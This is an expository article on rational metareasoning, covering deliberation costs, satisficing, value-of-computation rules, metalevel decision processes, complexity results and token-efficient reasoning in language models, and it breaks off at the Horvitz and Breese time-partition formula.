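# Rational Metareasoning and the Regress of Optimizing One's Own Optimizer

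## The cost of deciding, and the question it raises

Rational metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, in particular which computations to perform and when to stop and act. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all worked on it, because thinking uses up time, machinery or money, and an agent that ignores this can lose more by working out a good decision than it would have lost by making a bad one. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard illustration in 1967, in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability*, where someone has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Under the theory of expected utility, an agent weighs the value of each outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. The theory also requires the agent to act on everything that follows logically from what it knows, and the digit follows from the definition of pi.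 The bettor therefore has to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize is worth.

Suppose a bettor wins $10 for naming the right digit, and the machine time needed to find it costs $50. A blind guess is right one time in ten, so it is worth $1. Computing the digit guarantees the $10, a gain of $9, but costs $50. Choosing which digit to name is the bettor's *object-level* problem, the ordinary decision with the prize attached. Deciding whether to run the program is *metareasoning*. The $50 is a *deliberation cost*, a term that covers any time, compute or money used to reach a decision. The *value of the computation* is the expected improvement in the decision minus that cost. Here it is -$41, so running the program would be a waste.

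Savage wondered whether anyone could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking. In a draft quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he added that he was inclined to expect a paradox, though he could not demonstrate one. The problem extends beyond pi. The philosopher Ian Hacking, replying to Savage, called it "entirely general", since it concerns logical consequence as such. In an example from the economist Barton Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), an agent can take $100 for certain, or take a payoff that is nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent knows the rule for the second payoff but doesn't know which amount it gives. Lipman therefore treats him as uncertain about what his own information implies, and treats computation as a way of removing that uncertainty.

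The statistician I. J. Good proposed a different way around the difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. The bettor imagines an accomplice who knows the digit but won't reveal it, and bets on what the accomplice knows. This makes one-in-ten odds reasonable again, but it doesn't determine when computing the digit would be worth the money.

The economist Frank Knight had met the problem long before. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he listed the assumptions that a theory of perfect competition needs, including that people "know absolutely the consequences of their acts" and that changing a plan costs nothing, and he openly acknowledged that the list was artificial. He also remarked that when deliberation costs more than it is worth, the rational course is to be irrational. Here "rational" describes the choice of whether to deliberate, and "irrational"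 describes the unconsidered object-level choice that follows, so the remark does not contradict itself. Rakow, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Prophet* (2010), credits Knight with an early account of two systems of reasoning, one quick and prone to error, the other slower and governed by rules.

There is a good deal of evidence that people economize on thought. John Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996) surveyed experiments on errors of judgement, which psychologists trace to rules of thumb, or heuristics. Conlisk explained the survival of these error-prone rules by deliberation cost, meaning that a rule of thumb often gives an adequate answer when a fuller analysis would take too much effort. The errors also vary with incentives and experience, as one would expect if people were trading effort against accuracy. But when experimenters raised the rewards or gave subjects more chances to learn,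 the errors typically shrank only somewhat, which fits a rough trade-off better than an exact one.

### Satisficing

The best-known account of how an agent might decide with limited thinking comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who thought the fully calculating "economic man" needed drastic revision. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that an agent sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, look for an option whose outcome is sure to be satisfactory, and take it. He soon called this *satisficing*, from "satisfy" and "suffice".

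Simon's example is a person selling a house who considers any price of $15,000 or more satisfactory and anything less unsatisfactory. Simon called this threshold the *aspiration level*, a term he borrowed from psychologists. Both $16,000 and $25,000 meet it, but any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. One of Simon's answers to this objection is that the seller may never face that choice, because offers arrive one after another and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. The aspiration level also rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, which makes it more likely that the search ends in a sale.

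Simon worked out the best acceptance price in an appendix. Each day, it equals the price the seller can expect if he doesn't sell that day and sets his later acceptance prices as well as possible. If he must sell by some final day, he can start there and work backwards. In an invented example, he has three days and gets one offer a day, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day he takes any offer, which is worth $15,000 on average, so $15,000 is his acceptance price on the second day. Reaching the second day is then worth a third of $18,000 plus two thirds of $15,000, or $16,000, which is his acceptance price on the first day. With this policy he can expect about $16,667. A seller who simply holds out for at least $15,000 until the last day, without doing this arithmetic, can expect about $16,333.

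So the satisficing seller gives up about $333, but he also saves himself a lot of trouble. Simon pointed out that setting the price optimally requires almost complete information about the probability of every offer on every later day. If getting that information costs more than $333, the plain aspiration level is the better policy. The difficulty is that a seller who never does the arithmetic doesn't know the figure is $333. Simon expected real sellers to start high, watch the offers come in, and adjust. He also observed that rational adjustment can happen at more than one level, since an agent can choose sensibly within limits and also set the limits sensibly.

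The savings can be very large. He roughly estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. In two positions he tried, looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one cut the number of lines he had to examine to fewer than 100.

Two decades later, Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) drew a broader distinction. Behaviour is *substantively rational* when it suits the agent's goals within the limits that the situation sets, and *procedurally rational* when it results from appropriate deliberation. Simon's example is finding the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements. Given the prices and contents of the foods, there is one substantively rational answer, and it is the same for everyone with that goal. Procedural rationality concerns the method for finding that answer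 and how much work the method takes. Because an efficient method exists for the diet problem, a procedurally rational agent can find the substantively rational answer. For a travelling salesman who wants the shortest route through many cities, a finite search would find the optimal route, but the number of possible routes soon becomes too large for any computer to check. A theory of rationality for the salesman therefore has to be a theory of good procedures.

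### Charging for thought

A satisficing agent stops when an option is good enough. Another tradition keeps the language of maximizing but takes the time and effort of thinking into account. Good called maximizing expected utility in this way *type II rationality*, and maximizing it without counting that time and effort *type I rationality*. By the type II standard, Savage's bettor should guess.

William Baumol and Richard Quandt (1964), in *Rules of Thumb and Optimally Imperfect Decisions*, put the same thought in the economist's form. A more refined decision costs more to reach, so for many decisions a rough answer is the right one to aim at. They called the result an "optimally imperfect decision". Let B(t) be the expected payoff of the decision after an amount t of deliberation, and C(t) the cost of that deliberation. The agent wants the t that makes B(t) − C(t) as large as possible, and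 at that point

B′(t) = C′(t).

In words, the agent goes on refining the decision until the last bit of refinement brings in just what it costs.

For example, suppose a firm pays analysts $1,500 a day to help it decide how much to produce. Their first day of work raises expected profit by $8,000, the second by $4,000, the third by $2,000, and each later day by half as much as the day before. Under the rule, the firm should stop the analysis after three days, when it has added $14,000 to expected profit for $4,500. A fourth day would add only $1,000, for a net loss of $500. Further analysis could still improve the decision by up to $2,000, but it would cost more than it added.

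The condition depends on returns that diminish smoothly. Savage's digit fits it poorly because a half-finished computation of the digit may be worth nothing, while a finished one is worth the whole $9. The bettor therefore has to compare doing the whole computation with doing none of it.

Simon knew that one could redescribe his procedures this way, with a cost of computation, a marginal return and an optimal stopping point. He accepted this but thought it missed the important change, which was that the work had shifted from describing the best answer to devising procedures that people could carry out. In 1955 he had given a blunter reason, that an agent generally does not know these costs. The disagreement is only partly about words. To stop at the right moment by Baumol and Quandt's rule, the firm must estimate what a fourth day of analysis would bring in, and making that estimate takes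 work too. A firm that uses an aspiration level doesn't need this estimate, though somebody still has to choose the level.

### Optimizers and their levels

The firm might also ask whether its analysts use a good method. An *optimizer* is any procedure that searches for better settings, programs or actions. The analysts' method is a *level-1 optimizer*, because it works on the object-level problem of how much to produce. If the firm hires a consultant to find the analysts a better method, the consultant's procedure is a *level-2 optimizer*, because it works on the level-1 optimizer and not directly on the output figure.

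Simon once faced roughly the same problem as the consultant. He and three colleagues set out to devise a rule by which a factory could set its production level each period. Each period's decision affected the next through the stock carried over, and dynamic programming, the general technique for such linked problems, required far too much computing. So they assumed that costs followed a quadratic curve, though they did not believe real costs did so exactly. The assumption reduced the computing required, and it meant that the factory needed only the expected values of the quantities it was forecasting, with no information about their spread. The optimum they computed was exact for the simplified model, and Simon claimed only that it was a good decision for the real factory. Their effort went into devising the method, which the factory could then reuse every period.

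Whether such effort is worthwhile depends on how often the firm will use the result. Suppose the consultant charges $10,000, and there is an even chance that he finds a method by which the analysts do in one day what now takes them three. Success would save two days, or $3,000, on every output decision, so the expected saving is $1,500 each time. The $10,000 is a *search cost* because the firm pays it whether or not the consultant finds anything. The period over which the firm would use the new method is the *horizon*. If the firm sets output four times a year and expects to make the product for three more years, the expected saving over twelve decisions is $18,000, and the consultant is worth hiring. If it will drop the product after a year, the expected saving over four decisions is $6,000, which is less than his fee. In that case the analysts' method is a *rationally unoptimized part*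 of the firm, meaning a part that the firm could improve but for which the expected gain is less than the search cost.

The firm's position suggests that optimizing one's optimizer starts a *regress*. Whether to hire the consultant is itself a decision. The owner could pay for advice on it, but would then have to decide how much advice to buy, and so on, which is where Lipman's paper gets its title. If every decision about how to decide requires a further one, a rational agent seems to have nowhere to begin, unless the regress has a *fixed point*, a level beyond which adding more levels changes nothing.

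The other claim is that searching for improvements must at some point use more resources than the improvements return, so any rational agent leaves some of its parts unoptimized. The consultant example shows only that this can happen, with prices chosen to produce that result. Whether it must happen depends on how fast the gains shrink and on whether a better optimizer also makes the next search less demanding. Even if the claim is true, an agent that sensibly leaves some parts unoptimized may still have to compete with others that searched and got lucky.

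## How a single computation is priced

A firm that follows Baumol and Quandt's rule has to estimate what a fourth day of analysis would bring in before anyone has done the work. In *Principles of metareasoning* and the book *Do the Right Thing*, both published in 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how a program could make that kind of estimate for each step of its own reasoning. They treated a computation as a kind of action. Calculating a line of play in chess, for example, uses up time and changes only what the player believes about the moves, so it can help only through the move the player makes afterwards.

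The method comes from Ronald Howard's theory of information value (1966), which assigns a value to learning something before a decision. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), James Matheson extended the theory to computation in 1968, and Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search this way in the same year.

### The formula and the rule

An agent can take action A, which is worth 10 for certain, or action B, which is equally likely to be worth 13 or 5. B is worth 9 on average, so without further thought the agent takes A. Suppose a computation would reveal what B is worth. The agent would then switch to B if it is worth 13 and stay with A if it is worth 5, for an expected payoff of half of 13 plus half of 10, or 11.5. The gross value of the computation is the gain over taking A immediately, which is 1.5. If running the computation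 reduces the payoff by 1, the value of computation is 0.5 and the agent should run it. If running it reduces the payoff by 2, the agent should take A at once.

For the general formula, let b be the agent's present beliefs, b′ its beliefs after a computation c, and U(a | b) the expected payoff of action a under beliefs b. Then

VOC(c) = E[max<sub>a</sub> U(a | b′)] − max<sub>a</sub> U(a | b) − cost(c).

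The first term is the expected payoff of whichever action looks best after the computation. E stands for an average over the possible results, since the agent doesn't yet know which one it will get. The second term is the payoff of the action that looks best now. In the example, the three terms are 11.5, 10 and 1.

On average, the computation leaves the agent's estimate of B at 9. All of the gain comes from the chance that the agent will change its choice. If B could only be worth 9.5 or 8.5, the computation would be worth nothing, because the agent would take A either way. It would still yield just as much information as before, because it would still settle an even-odds question about B. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows that expected information gain matches decision value when the agent's loss is the logarithmic score for probability forecasts, but not for decisions in general.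 A program that chose its computations by how much uncertainty they removed could spend a lot of time on questions that don't affect what it does.

*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999) summarizes the resulting control rule from the third chapter of the book. The agent keeps running the available computation with the highest value until every remaining value is negative, then takes the action that currently looks best.

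Liu also lists the simplifications that make the cost term manageable. Russell and Wefald split the payoff of acting after a delay into an intrinsic payoff, which ignores the delay, and a time cost. Ideally, the time cost depends only on how long the computation lasts, and is the same whichever action the agent takes. Tolpin and Shimony (2011), in *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics*, note that the split is possible only under certain assumptions. These fail for a traveller choosing between walking and a train that leaves in five minutes, because thinking for ten minutes makes almost no difference if he walks but makes him miss the train.

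The agent also needs to know how likely each result of a computation is before running it. Simon questioned whether agents know what resources thinking requires, and the same doubt applies to these probabilities. Russell and Wefald's partly practical answer was that a program that repeatedly faces the same kind of problem can collect statistics on how far a given type of computation has shifted its estimates in the past. Their game-playing programs relied on such statistics, gathered in advance.

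### Looking one step ahead

The formula above is exact only if the agent acts as soon as the computation is over. If the agent may keep thinking, the true value of a computation is what the agent gains by running it and continuing in the best possible way, less the cost of everything it runs. To avoid calculating this, Russell and Wefald made two assumptions. Under the *meta-greedy assumption*, the agent evaluates only individual computations, not combinations of them. With ten computations available, it makes ten evaluations instead of one for each of the 1,023 nonempty subsets. Under the *single-step assumption*, the agent evaluates each computation as though it will act immediately afterwards.

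A small change to the example makes both assumptions fail. Let A again be worth 10, and let B be worth 8 plus two independent parts, each equally likely to be +1.5 or −1.5. Each part can be revealed by a separate computation that costs 0.05. After one computation, the agent's estimate of B is either 9.5 or 6.5. Both are below 10, so neither computation alone can change the choice, and each has a value of −0.05. An agent that follows the rule therefore takes A without running either computation. But if it ran both, there would be a one in four chance of finding that B is worth 11, a gain of 1. The pair therefore has a gross value of 0.25 and, after its cost of 0.10, a net value of 0.15.

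Dropping either assumption corrects the error. An agent that drops the meta-greedy assumption can evaluate the pair as one package and finds its value of 0.15. An agent that drops the single-step assumption can evaluate the first computation together with what it would do next. If the first part is bad, B can no longer beat A and the agent stops, which saves the second 0.05 half the time and raises the value to 0.175.

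*MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2012) deals with programs that choose a move by simulating many random games. Because the payoff of a move is bounded, one more simulated game often cannot change which move looks best, so its one-step value is zero. A batch of games may still be worth the computing time, in which case a program that looks only one step ahead stops too soon.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and can run simulations of its effect on each city. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard costs 20. The chance of serious damage to a given city is initially 10%, so leaving people where they are has an expected cost of 2, and the manager would evacuate. One reassuring simulation lowers the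 chance to 5% and the expected cost to exactly 1, which only makes her indifferent, so a single simulation is worth nothing. Two reassuring simulations lower the expected cost to 0.67, which is 0.33 less than the cost of evacuating. Both will be reassuring about 86% of the time, so two simulations are worth up to 0.28 per city.

The one-step estimate is right when each further computation adds less than the one before it. This was true for the firm with the analysts, so it could safely have decided when to stop by looking only one day ahead. But under one-step pricing, Savage's bettor would never start computing the digit, however cheap the machine time, because only the last step improves the bet.

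Hay and colleagues proved that whenever an agent looking one step ahead would go on computing, an agent with the best possible policy would too. So the one-step agent never computes for too long, though it can stop too early. They also proved a partial converse, that stopping is optimal if the one-step agent would stop now and in every situation that further computing could lead to.

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) showed that the single-step assumption is untenable in general, but still relied on it in a program for the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, which searches all lines of play to a fixed depth except those it can prove irrelevant. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, but Russell and Wefald's examined far fewer of them.

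*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), written around 1990 but put online much later, made the units of computation smaller. The earlier program examined all the replies to a move at once, while the new one estimated the value of examining each reply separately. Suppose the best move so far is worth 10, and the program is considering another move to which the opponent has ten replies. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. If the first reply leaves the program with 7, the other nine cannot raise the move's value above 7, so the program gains nothing by examining them and moves on. When the replies are less decisive, the program estimates from a few of them how bad the worst is likely to be, which Russell compared to satisficing.

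The new program won 8 games and lost 8 against alpha-beta search to a depth of two moves, examining 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. Against a search to a depth of six, it won 6 and lost 2, examining 76,371 positions while its opponent examined 4,640,323, about 60 times as many. Eight games are too few to show that it was the stronger player, and Russell called the results preliminary. The difference in positions examined is too large to be an accident, but it doesn't account for the time the program spent choosing which positions to examine.

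### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

Valuing computations without the single-step assumption requires treating deliberation as a series of linked choices. Hay and colleagues did this with the *metalevel decision process*, a type of Markov decision process, which is a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward at each move. The state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. The actions are the computations it can still run, plus one that ends deliberation. Each computation has a reward of −c, where c is the penalty for running it, and stopping has a reward equal to the expected payoff of the action that looks best at that point. A *policy* specifies what to do in every state, and its value is the expected payoff of the final choice minus c times the expected number of computations.

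For small problems one can find the best policy by working backwards, as Simon did for the house seller. The table shows this calculation for the example with two hidden parts.

| Results so far | Payoff if the agent stops | Expected payoff if it computes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part good | 10 | ½ × 11 + ½ × 10 − 0.05 = 10.45 | Compute |
| First part bad | 10 | 10 − 0.05 = 9.95 | Stop |
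| None | 10 | ½ × 10.45 + ½ × 10 − 0.05 = 10.175 | Compute |

The best policy is to start computing even though the first step cannot be worthwhile by itself. The earlier 0.175 is the difference between 10.175 and 10.

Hay and colleagues also derived limits on how much an ideal agent should think. The expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information (the gain from learning everything relevant for free) divided by the cost of one computation. Here that is 0.25 divided by 0.05, or five. The limit applies only to the average, and a particular run can go on much longer. They show this with one option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal chance. The agent can simulate the second option, and only the difference between successes and failures matters for its beliefs. At a cost of 0.007 per simulation,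 for instance, the best policy is to continue until successes lead or trail failures by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. But whenever the tally is level, there is a four in nine chance that it will be level again two simulations later, which puts the agent back where it began. About once in 7,500 decisions, it runs 24 simulations or more. These cost at least 0.168, while the most it could gain from choosing the second option is 0.167. So even an ideal reasoner will occasionally spend more on a decision than the decision is worth, because it can't recover past costs and the next simulation is still worth running.

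In other cases, the number of simulations has a limit. If the agent compares an option of known value with one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each one. When c is 0.001, the limit is 247.

The value of a computation also depends on options it does not examine. In another of their examples, one option is worth 1.5 or −1.5, a second is worth 1.75 or 0.25, and a third has a known worth. Finding out what either of the first two is worth costs 0.2. If the third option is worth 0, the best choice is to examine the first, for a net gain of 0.05. If the third is worth 1, the best choice is to examine the second, for a net gain of about 0.2. An agent therefore can't calculate the value of examining the first option once and reuse it when the alternatives change.

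Hay and colleagues proposed the *blinkered policy* as a compromise between the one-step rule and the full solution. The agent considers any number of further computations, as long as they are all about the same option. That would be enough to find the pair in the example above, since both parts belong to B. In tests with 25 options, the blinkered policy did clearly better than the other methods they tried. The one-step policy stopped early because it soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

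Hay and colleagues also used the theory to criticize how Go programs of the time decided which moves to simulate. Those programs used rules designed for *bandit problems*, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and the winnings from every pull count. In Go, only the move finally played counts. A bandit rule therefore too rarely simulates moves that look poor now but might turn out well, and it has no way to decide when to stop. Hay and colleagues changed the rule for choosing among the immediate moves in Pachi, a strong Go program, so that it estimated how likely further simulations were to change the choice. When the estimate fell below a threshold, the program moved and saved its unused simulations for later turns. On a 9×9 board with 10,000 simulated games per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the original. Its advantage was greatest with an intermediate number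 of simulations. With very few, stopping early led to bad moves, and with very many, the saved simulations helped little on later turns.

All of this assumes that the agent knows how the world responds to its actions and is uncertain only about what its calculations will show. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) extends the metalevel process to agents still learning about their environment, which must weigh what they can learn by thinking against what they can learn by acting.

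### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Many programs are *anytime algorithms*, which produce a usable answer early, keep improving it, and can be interrupted at any time. The only metalevel question is whether to let the algorithm run a little longer, which is simpler than choosing among many computations.

A company might use a program to plan delivery routes, with each minute of planning costing $5. The current plan saves the company $60. From earlier runs, the company knows that a $60 plan has a 20% chance of improving to $80 in the next minute, and that an $80 plan has a 50% chance per minute of improving to $120, after which there is nothing more to gain. At $60, one more minute adds $4 on average and costs $5, so a manager who looks only one minute ahead stops the program. But going from $80 to $120 takes two minutes on average, which costs $10, so an $80 plan is worth $110 if the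 program keeps running. Reaching $80 takes five minutes on average, which costs $25. Running the program until it reaches $120 is therefore worth $85 on average, compared with $60 for stopping now.

Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein (2001) developed the general method for such problems. They modeled an algorithm by the probability that its answer will move from one level of quality to another in a given time, then used dynamic programming to find the best stopping policy. The policy depends on both the quality of the current answer and the running time, so it can stop a run early if it has gone well and extend one that is still likely to improve. They also accounted for the time spent checking quality, since a program that does so every second may have little time left to improve the answer.

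### Learning what to compute

Working backwards through every possible state is practical only for small problems, so Callaway and colleagues had a program learn a good policy instead. If more thinking never makes decisions worse on average, the gross benefit of starting to think is at least the one-step value and at most the value of perfect information, both of which are easier to calculate. They therefore estimated the value of a computation as a weighted average of these two and the value of perfect information about only the part of the problem that the computation concerns, minus a multiple of the cost. The program found good weights by trying different ones on many practice problems.

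In the two-part example, the one-step value of the first computation is 0 and perfect information is worth 0.25. With a weight of one half on each, and the cost counted twice to allow for the second computation, the estimate is 0.125 − 0.10 = 0.025. The estimate is positive, so the agent starts. If the first part is good, the estimate for the second computation rises to 0.40 and the agent continues. If it is bad, the estimate is −0.10 and the agent stops. This rule takes three multiplications and gives the best policy here, though with other weights it would not.

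Callaway and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem. In the first, the program could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting which of two things would happen. The learned policy scored at most 5.2% below the best possible policy, and on average 20% above the meta-greedy one. In the second, it chose among two to five options of unknown worth:

| Policy | Average payoff after costs |
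|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 |
| Learned | 0.654 |
| Meta-greedy | 0.60 |
| General-purpose deep learning | 0.58 |
| Always think as much as possible | 0.20 |

The learned policy reached 99.1% of the best possible result. The blinkered policy did slightly better, but it applies only when each computation concerns a single option. In the third kind of problem, the program planned a route through a branching tree, where information about one point affected many routes. On trees small enough for the researchers to calculate the optimum, the learned policy reached 98.4% of it. Across all tree sizes, it averaged 0.392 per step, against 0.368 for a version of the blinkered policy adapted to trees and 0.307 for the meta-greedy policy.

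In that table, looking one step ahead gives up about 9% of the attainable payoff, while deliberating to the limit gives up about 70%, the largest loss. In the first problem, Callaway and colleagues found that the right weights depend on the penalty for each computation. When the penalty was small, the value of perfect information was the better guide, because the agent could run a long series of computations. When it was large, the one-step value was enough by itself, since the agent would rarely run more than one.

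These were all toy problems except the tornado scenario, which was hypothetical. In that scenario, the learned policy made better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities, even after the researchers subtracted the time spent choosing which simulations to run. Callaway and colleagues also noted that the program had an exact model of its own computations, including the possible results of each and their probabilities. A program in ordinary use would first have to learn such a model.

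### Reasoning length in language models

Language models often do better when they write out their reasoning first, but each token, or small unit of text, takes computing time to generate. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) scored each piece of written reasoning by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer, minus a fixed penalty per token. The model wrote four attempts at each question, and over five rounds the researchers trained it on those that scored above the average for that question. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that keeps any reasoning that ends in a right answer, whatever its length. A model with 3 billion parameters used 23% fewer tokens per answer (171 instead of 223) and got 50.1% of the questions right instead of 47.4%. One with 8 billion used 32% fewer (146 instead of 215) and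 got 63.5% right instead of 61.9%. Both differences in accuracy are within the margin of error. The models wrote up to half as much on easy questions as on hard ones. A commercially tuned version of the smaller model, which had seen far more training data, reached 53.2% with 259 tokens, so the shortest reasoning was not always the most accurate. Unlike Russell and Wefald's method, this one applies the penalty during training, when the right answer is available. When the model later answers a question, it follows habits learned in training and does not estimate the value of its next token. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, proposed adding a separate step in which a model judges how difficult a task is before it starts, but they did not test it.

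## What metareasoning itself costs

An agent that estimates whether its computations are worth doing, as Russell's game-playing program did, also spends time on the estimates. This time is almost negligible when each estimate is a short calculation, as in Russell and Wefald's rule. But finding the best possible choice of computations can take more work than solving the object-level problem itself.

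### How hard the best choice is to find

*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) classifies the computational difficulty of three problems that most metareasoning systems face in some form. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as difficult as every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a quick method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

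One of the three problems is how to divide a fixed amount of time among several anytime algorithms. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a newspaper company receives its orders by midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It has a default plan for each city and a program that can improve each plan, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it can save 4 units by spending all six on the third city, which received no time in the five-hour example.

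Even with this perfect foresight, dividing the time is NP-complete. The program may run for a while in a city before it saves anything, so the company has to choose which cities are worth starting on. This is like packing a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items, which is also NP-complete. Start-up time corresponds to an item's weight, and savings to its value. If each additional hour in a city saved less than the one before, the company could give each hour to the city where it would save most. Conitzer and Sandholm doubted that real algorithms follow this pattern, because many need a set-up phase and others stall until they switch to a different way of searching. With three cities and five hours, the company can still try all 21 ways of assigning whole hours. The problem becomes hard when there are many cities and many small steps of time.

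Another problem is deciding which options to examine before choosing one. Suppose a robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig. The first site has a one in eight chance of gold, worth 5, the second an even chance of silver, worth 3, and the third an even chance of copper, worth 2. Finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. The test for silver takes three units of time and the test for copper takes two, and both are always right. The test for gold takes two units and is right 14 times out of 15. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't.

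This plan is worth about 2.28 on average. The best plan that starts with copper is worth 2.25, the best that starts with gold is worth 2.23, and digging for silver without testing is worth 1.5. So the robot gains a lot by testing but very little by choosing the best first test. Yet Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing the best first test is NP-hard in general, even if the robot can test each option only once, each test has two possible results, and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. They asked only about the first test because a complete plan needs a branch for every possible result and can be exponentially long.

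The last problem is choosing which questions to ask to find out what situation one is in. A robot stops at a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole 1, and walking away 0. The wrong move destroys the robot, so it must be certain what the gap is before doing anything except walking away. It can check whether it is indoors, drop something into the gap and listen, or see whether it can walk around the gap, but some answers fit more than one possibility.

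If the robot has time for only one check, it should find out whether it is indoors, since neither of the others could make it certain. If it has time for two, it should drop something first. If it hears the object land, it should check whether it is indoors, and otherwise it should try to walk around. This plan is worth 5/12, while the best it can do if it starts with either of the other checks, including the one that is best alone, is 1/3.

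This problem is NP-hard even when each situation allows only one answer to each question. When chance can affect the answers, it is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems can be harder than anything in NP. The robot has to plan as though it were playing a game against chance, because chance picks the answer to each question before the robot picks the next one.

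These results concern the worst-case difficulty of finding exact optima under a fixed limit on deliberation. Conitzer and Sandholm left open how hard the problems are when the agent can think for as long as it likes but each step of thinking lowers its utility, as in Hay and colleagues' metalevel process. They wrote that their results show an agent can't always carry out the policy that decision theory recommends, and that they did not mean this as an argument against metareasoning.

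### Thinking or acting

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) gave the agent a simpler choice: keep planning or act. A drone faces this choice in flight. Gravity pulls on it while it plans, so it must either use power to stay in place or end up somewhere else by the time it finishes.

One model of metareasoning starts with an ordinary Markov decision process, such as a map with winds and a destination, and a planning program that the agent can pause at any moment to get a recommended action. These are combined into a larger process, in which each state consists of the agent's position in the world and the exact internal state of the planning program. The agent can either take the recommended action or let the program run for another step. Running the program changes its internal state, and the agent's position may also change if a wind is blowing.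 Thinking and acting have costs in the same units, so the best policy for the larger process specifies whether to think or act in every situation.

Lin and colleagues proved that solving the larger process takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning program to the end. One can run the program until it finishes, recording every internal state, then pair each state with every position in the world and solve the resulting process by a standard method. This doesn't conflict with Conitzer and Sandholm's results, because the agent has only one program, whose steps come in a fixed order, so it chooses when to run the next step and doesn't have to compare exponentially many combinations.

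A polynomial increase in computing time can still be far too much. If a map has 10,000 positions and the planner takes a million steps, the larger process has ten billion states. The agent would then have to decide how to divide its time between planning and working out how long to plan, which moves the problem up one level and begins a regress. Building the larger process may also require running the planner to the end, by which time the agent already has its plan. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planner will get from each internal state to the next. An agent that doesn't know this would have to learn it from experience, which takes still more computing.

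They therefore replaced the exact solution with an estimate. Their planner keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action, which falls as the planner runs. They assume that the next round of planning will lower each limit by no more than the last round did, and that the limits for different actions will fall in proportion. They then estimate how likely one more round is to change the recommended action and how much the change would reduce the expected cost. Like Russell and Wefald's single-step rule, the method assumes that the agent will stop thinking after that round. The computation needed for the estimate grows only in proportion to the number of available actions.

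Lin and colleagues tested the method on a windy grid of 100 by 100 cells, with 1,000 runs for each setting. They also calculated how much planning could save by comparing the cost of reaching the goal under the agent's initial rule of thumb with the cost under the best plan if planning were free.

| World | Rule of thumb | Best plan, if planning is free | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random winds, various prices of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
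| Random winds, various prices of moving | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Very expensive starting point | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| The same, with an extra helpful wind | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

In the worlds with random winds, the method beat all the simpler schedules at every penalty level. One of these schedules was to plan for a fixed number of rounds and then act. The method beat it even when the number of rounds was the best one for each penalty level, which an agent couldn't have known beforehand. When the penalty for thinking and moving was about ten times as high at the starting point as elsewhere, the agent moved away quickly and planned where the penalty was lower.

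Metareasoning gained little in the world where the wind carried a thinking agent away from the goal. The best policy there was roughly to plan for one to three rounds and then leave. The agent often did well, but it sometimes thought too long and drifted into unfamiliar places, where it had to think again before it could make any estimate. It did much better when an extra wind could bring it back. Looking several rounds ahead should in theory correct the single-step rule's tendency to stop too early, but it gave poor results because prediction errors accumulated.

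### Dividing the time in advance

An agent can also use metareasoning to find a faster way of solving its problem before it begins. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, asked how much time should go into this. They called it the *metareasoning-partition problem* and divided the total time into three parts:

t = t<sub>m</sub> + t<sub>e</sub> + t<sub>mm</sub>.

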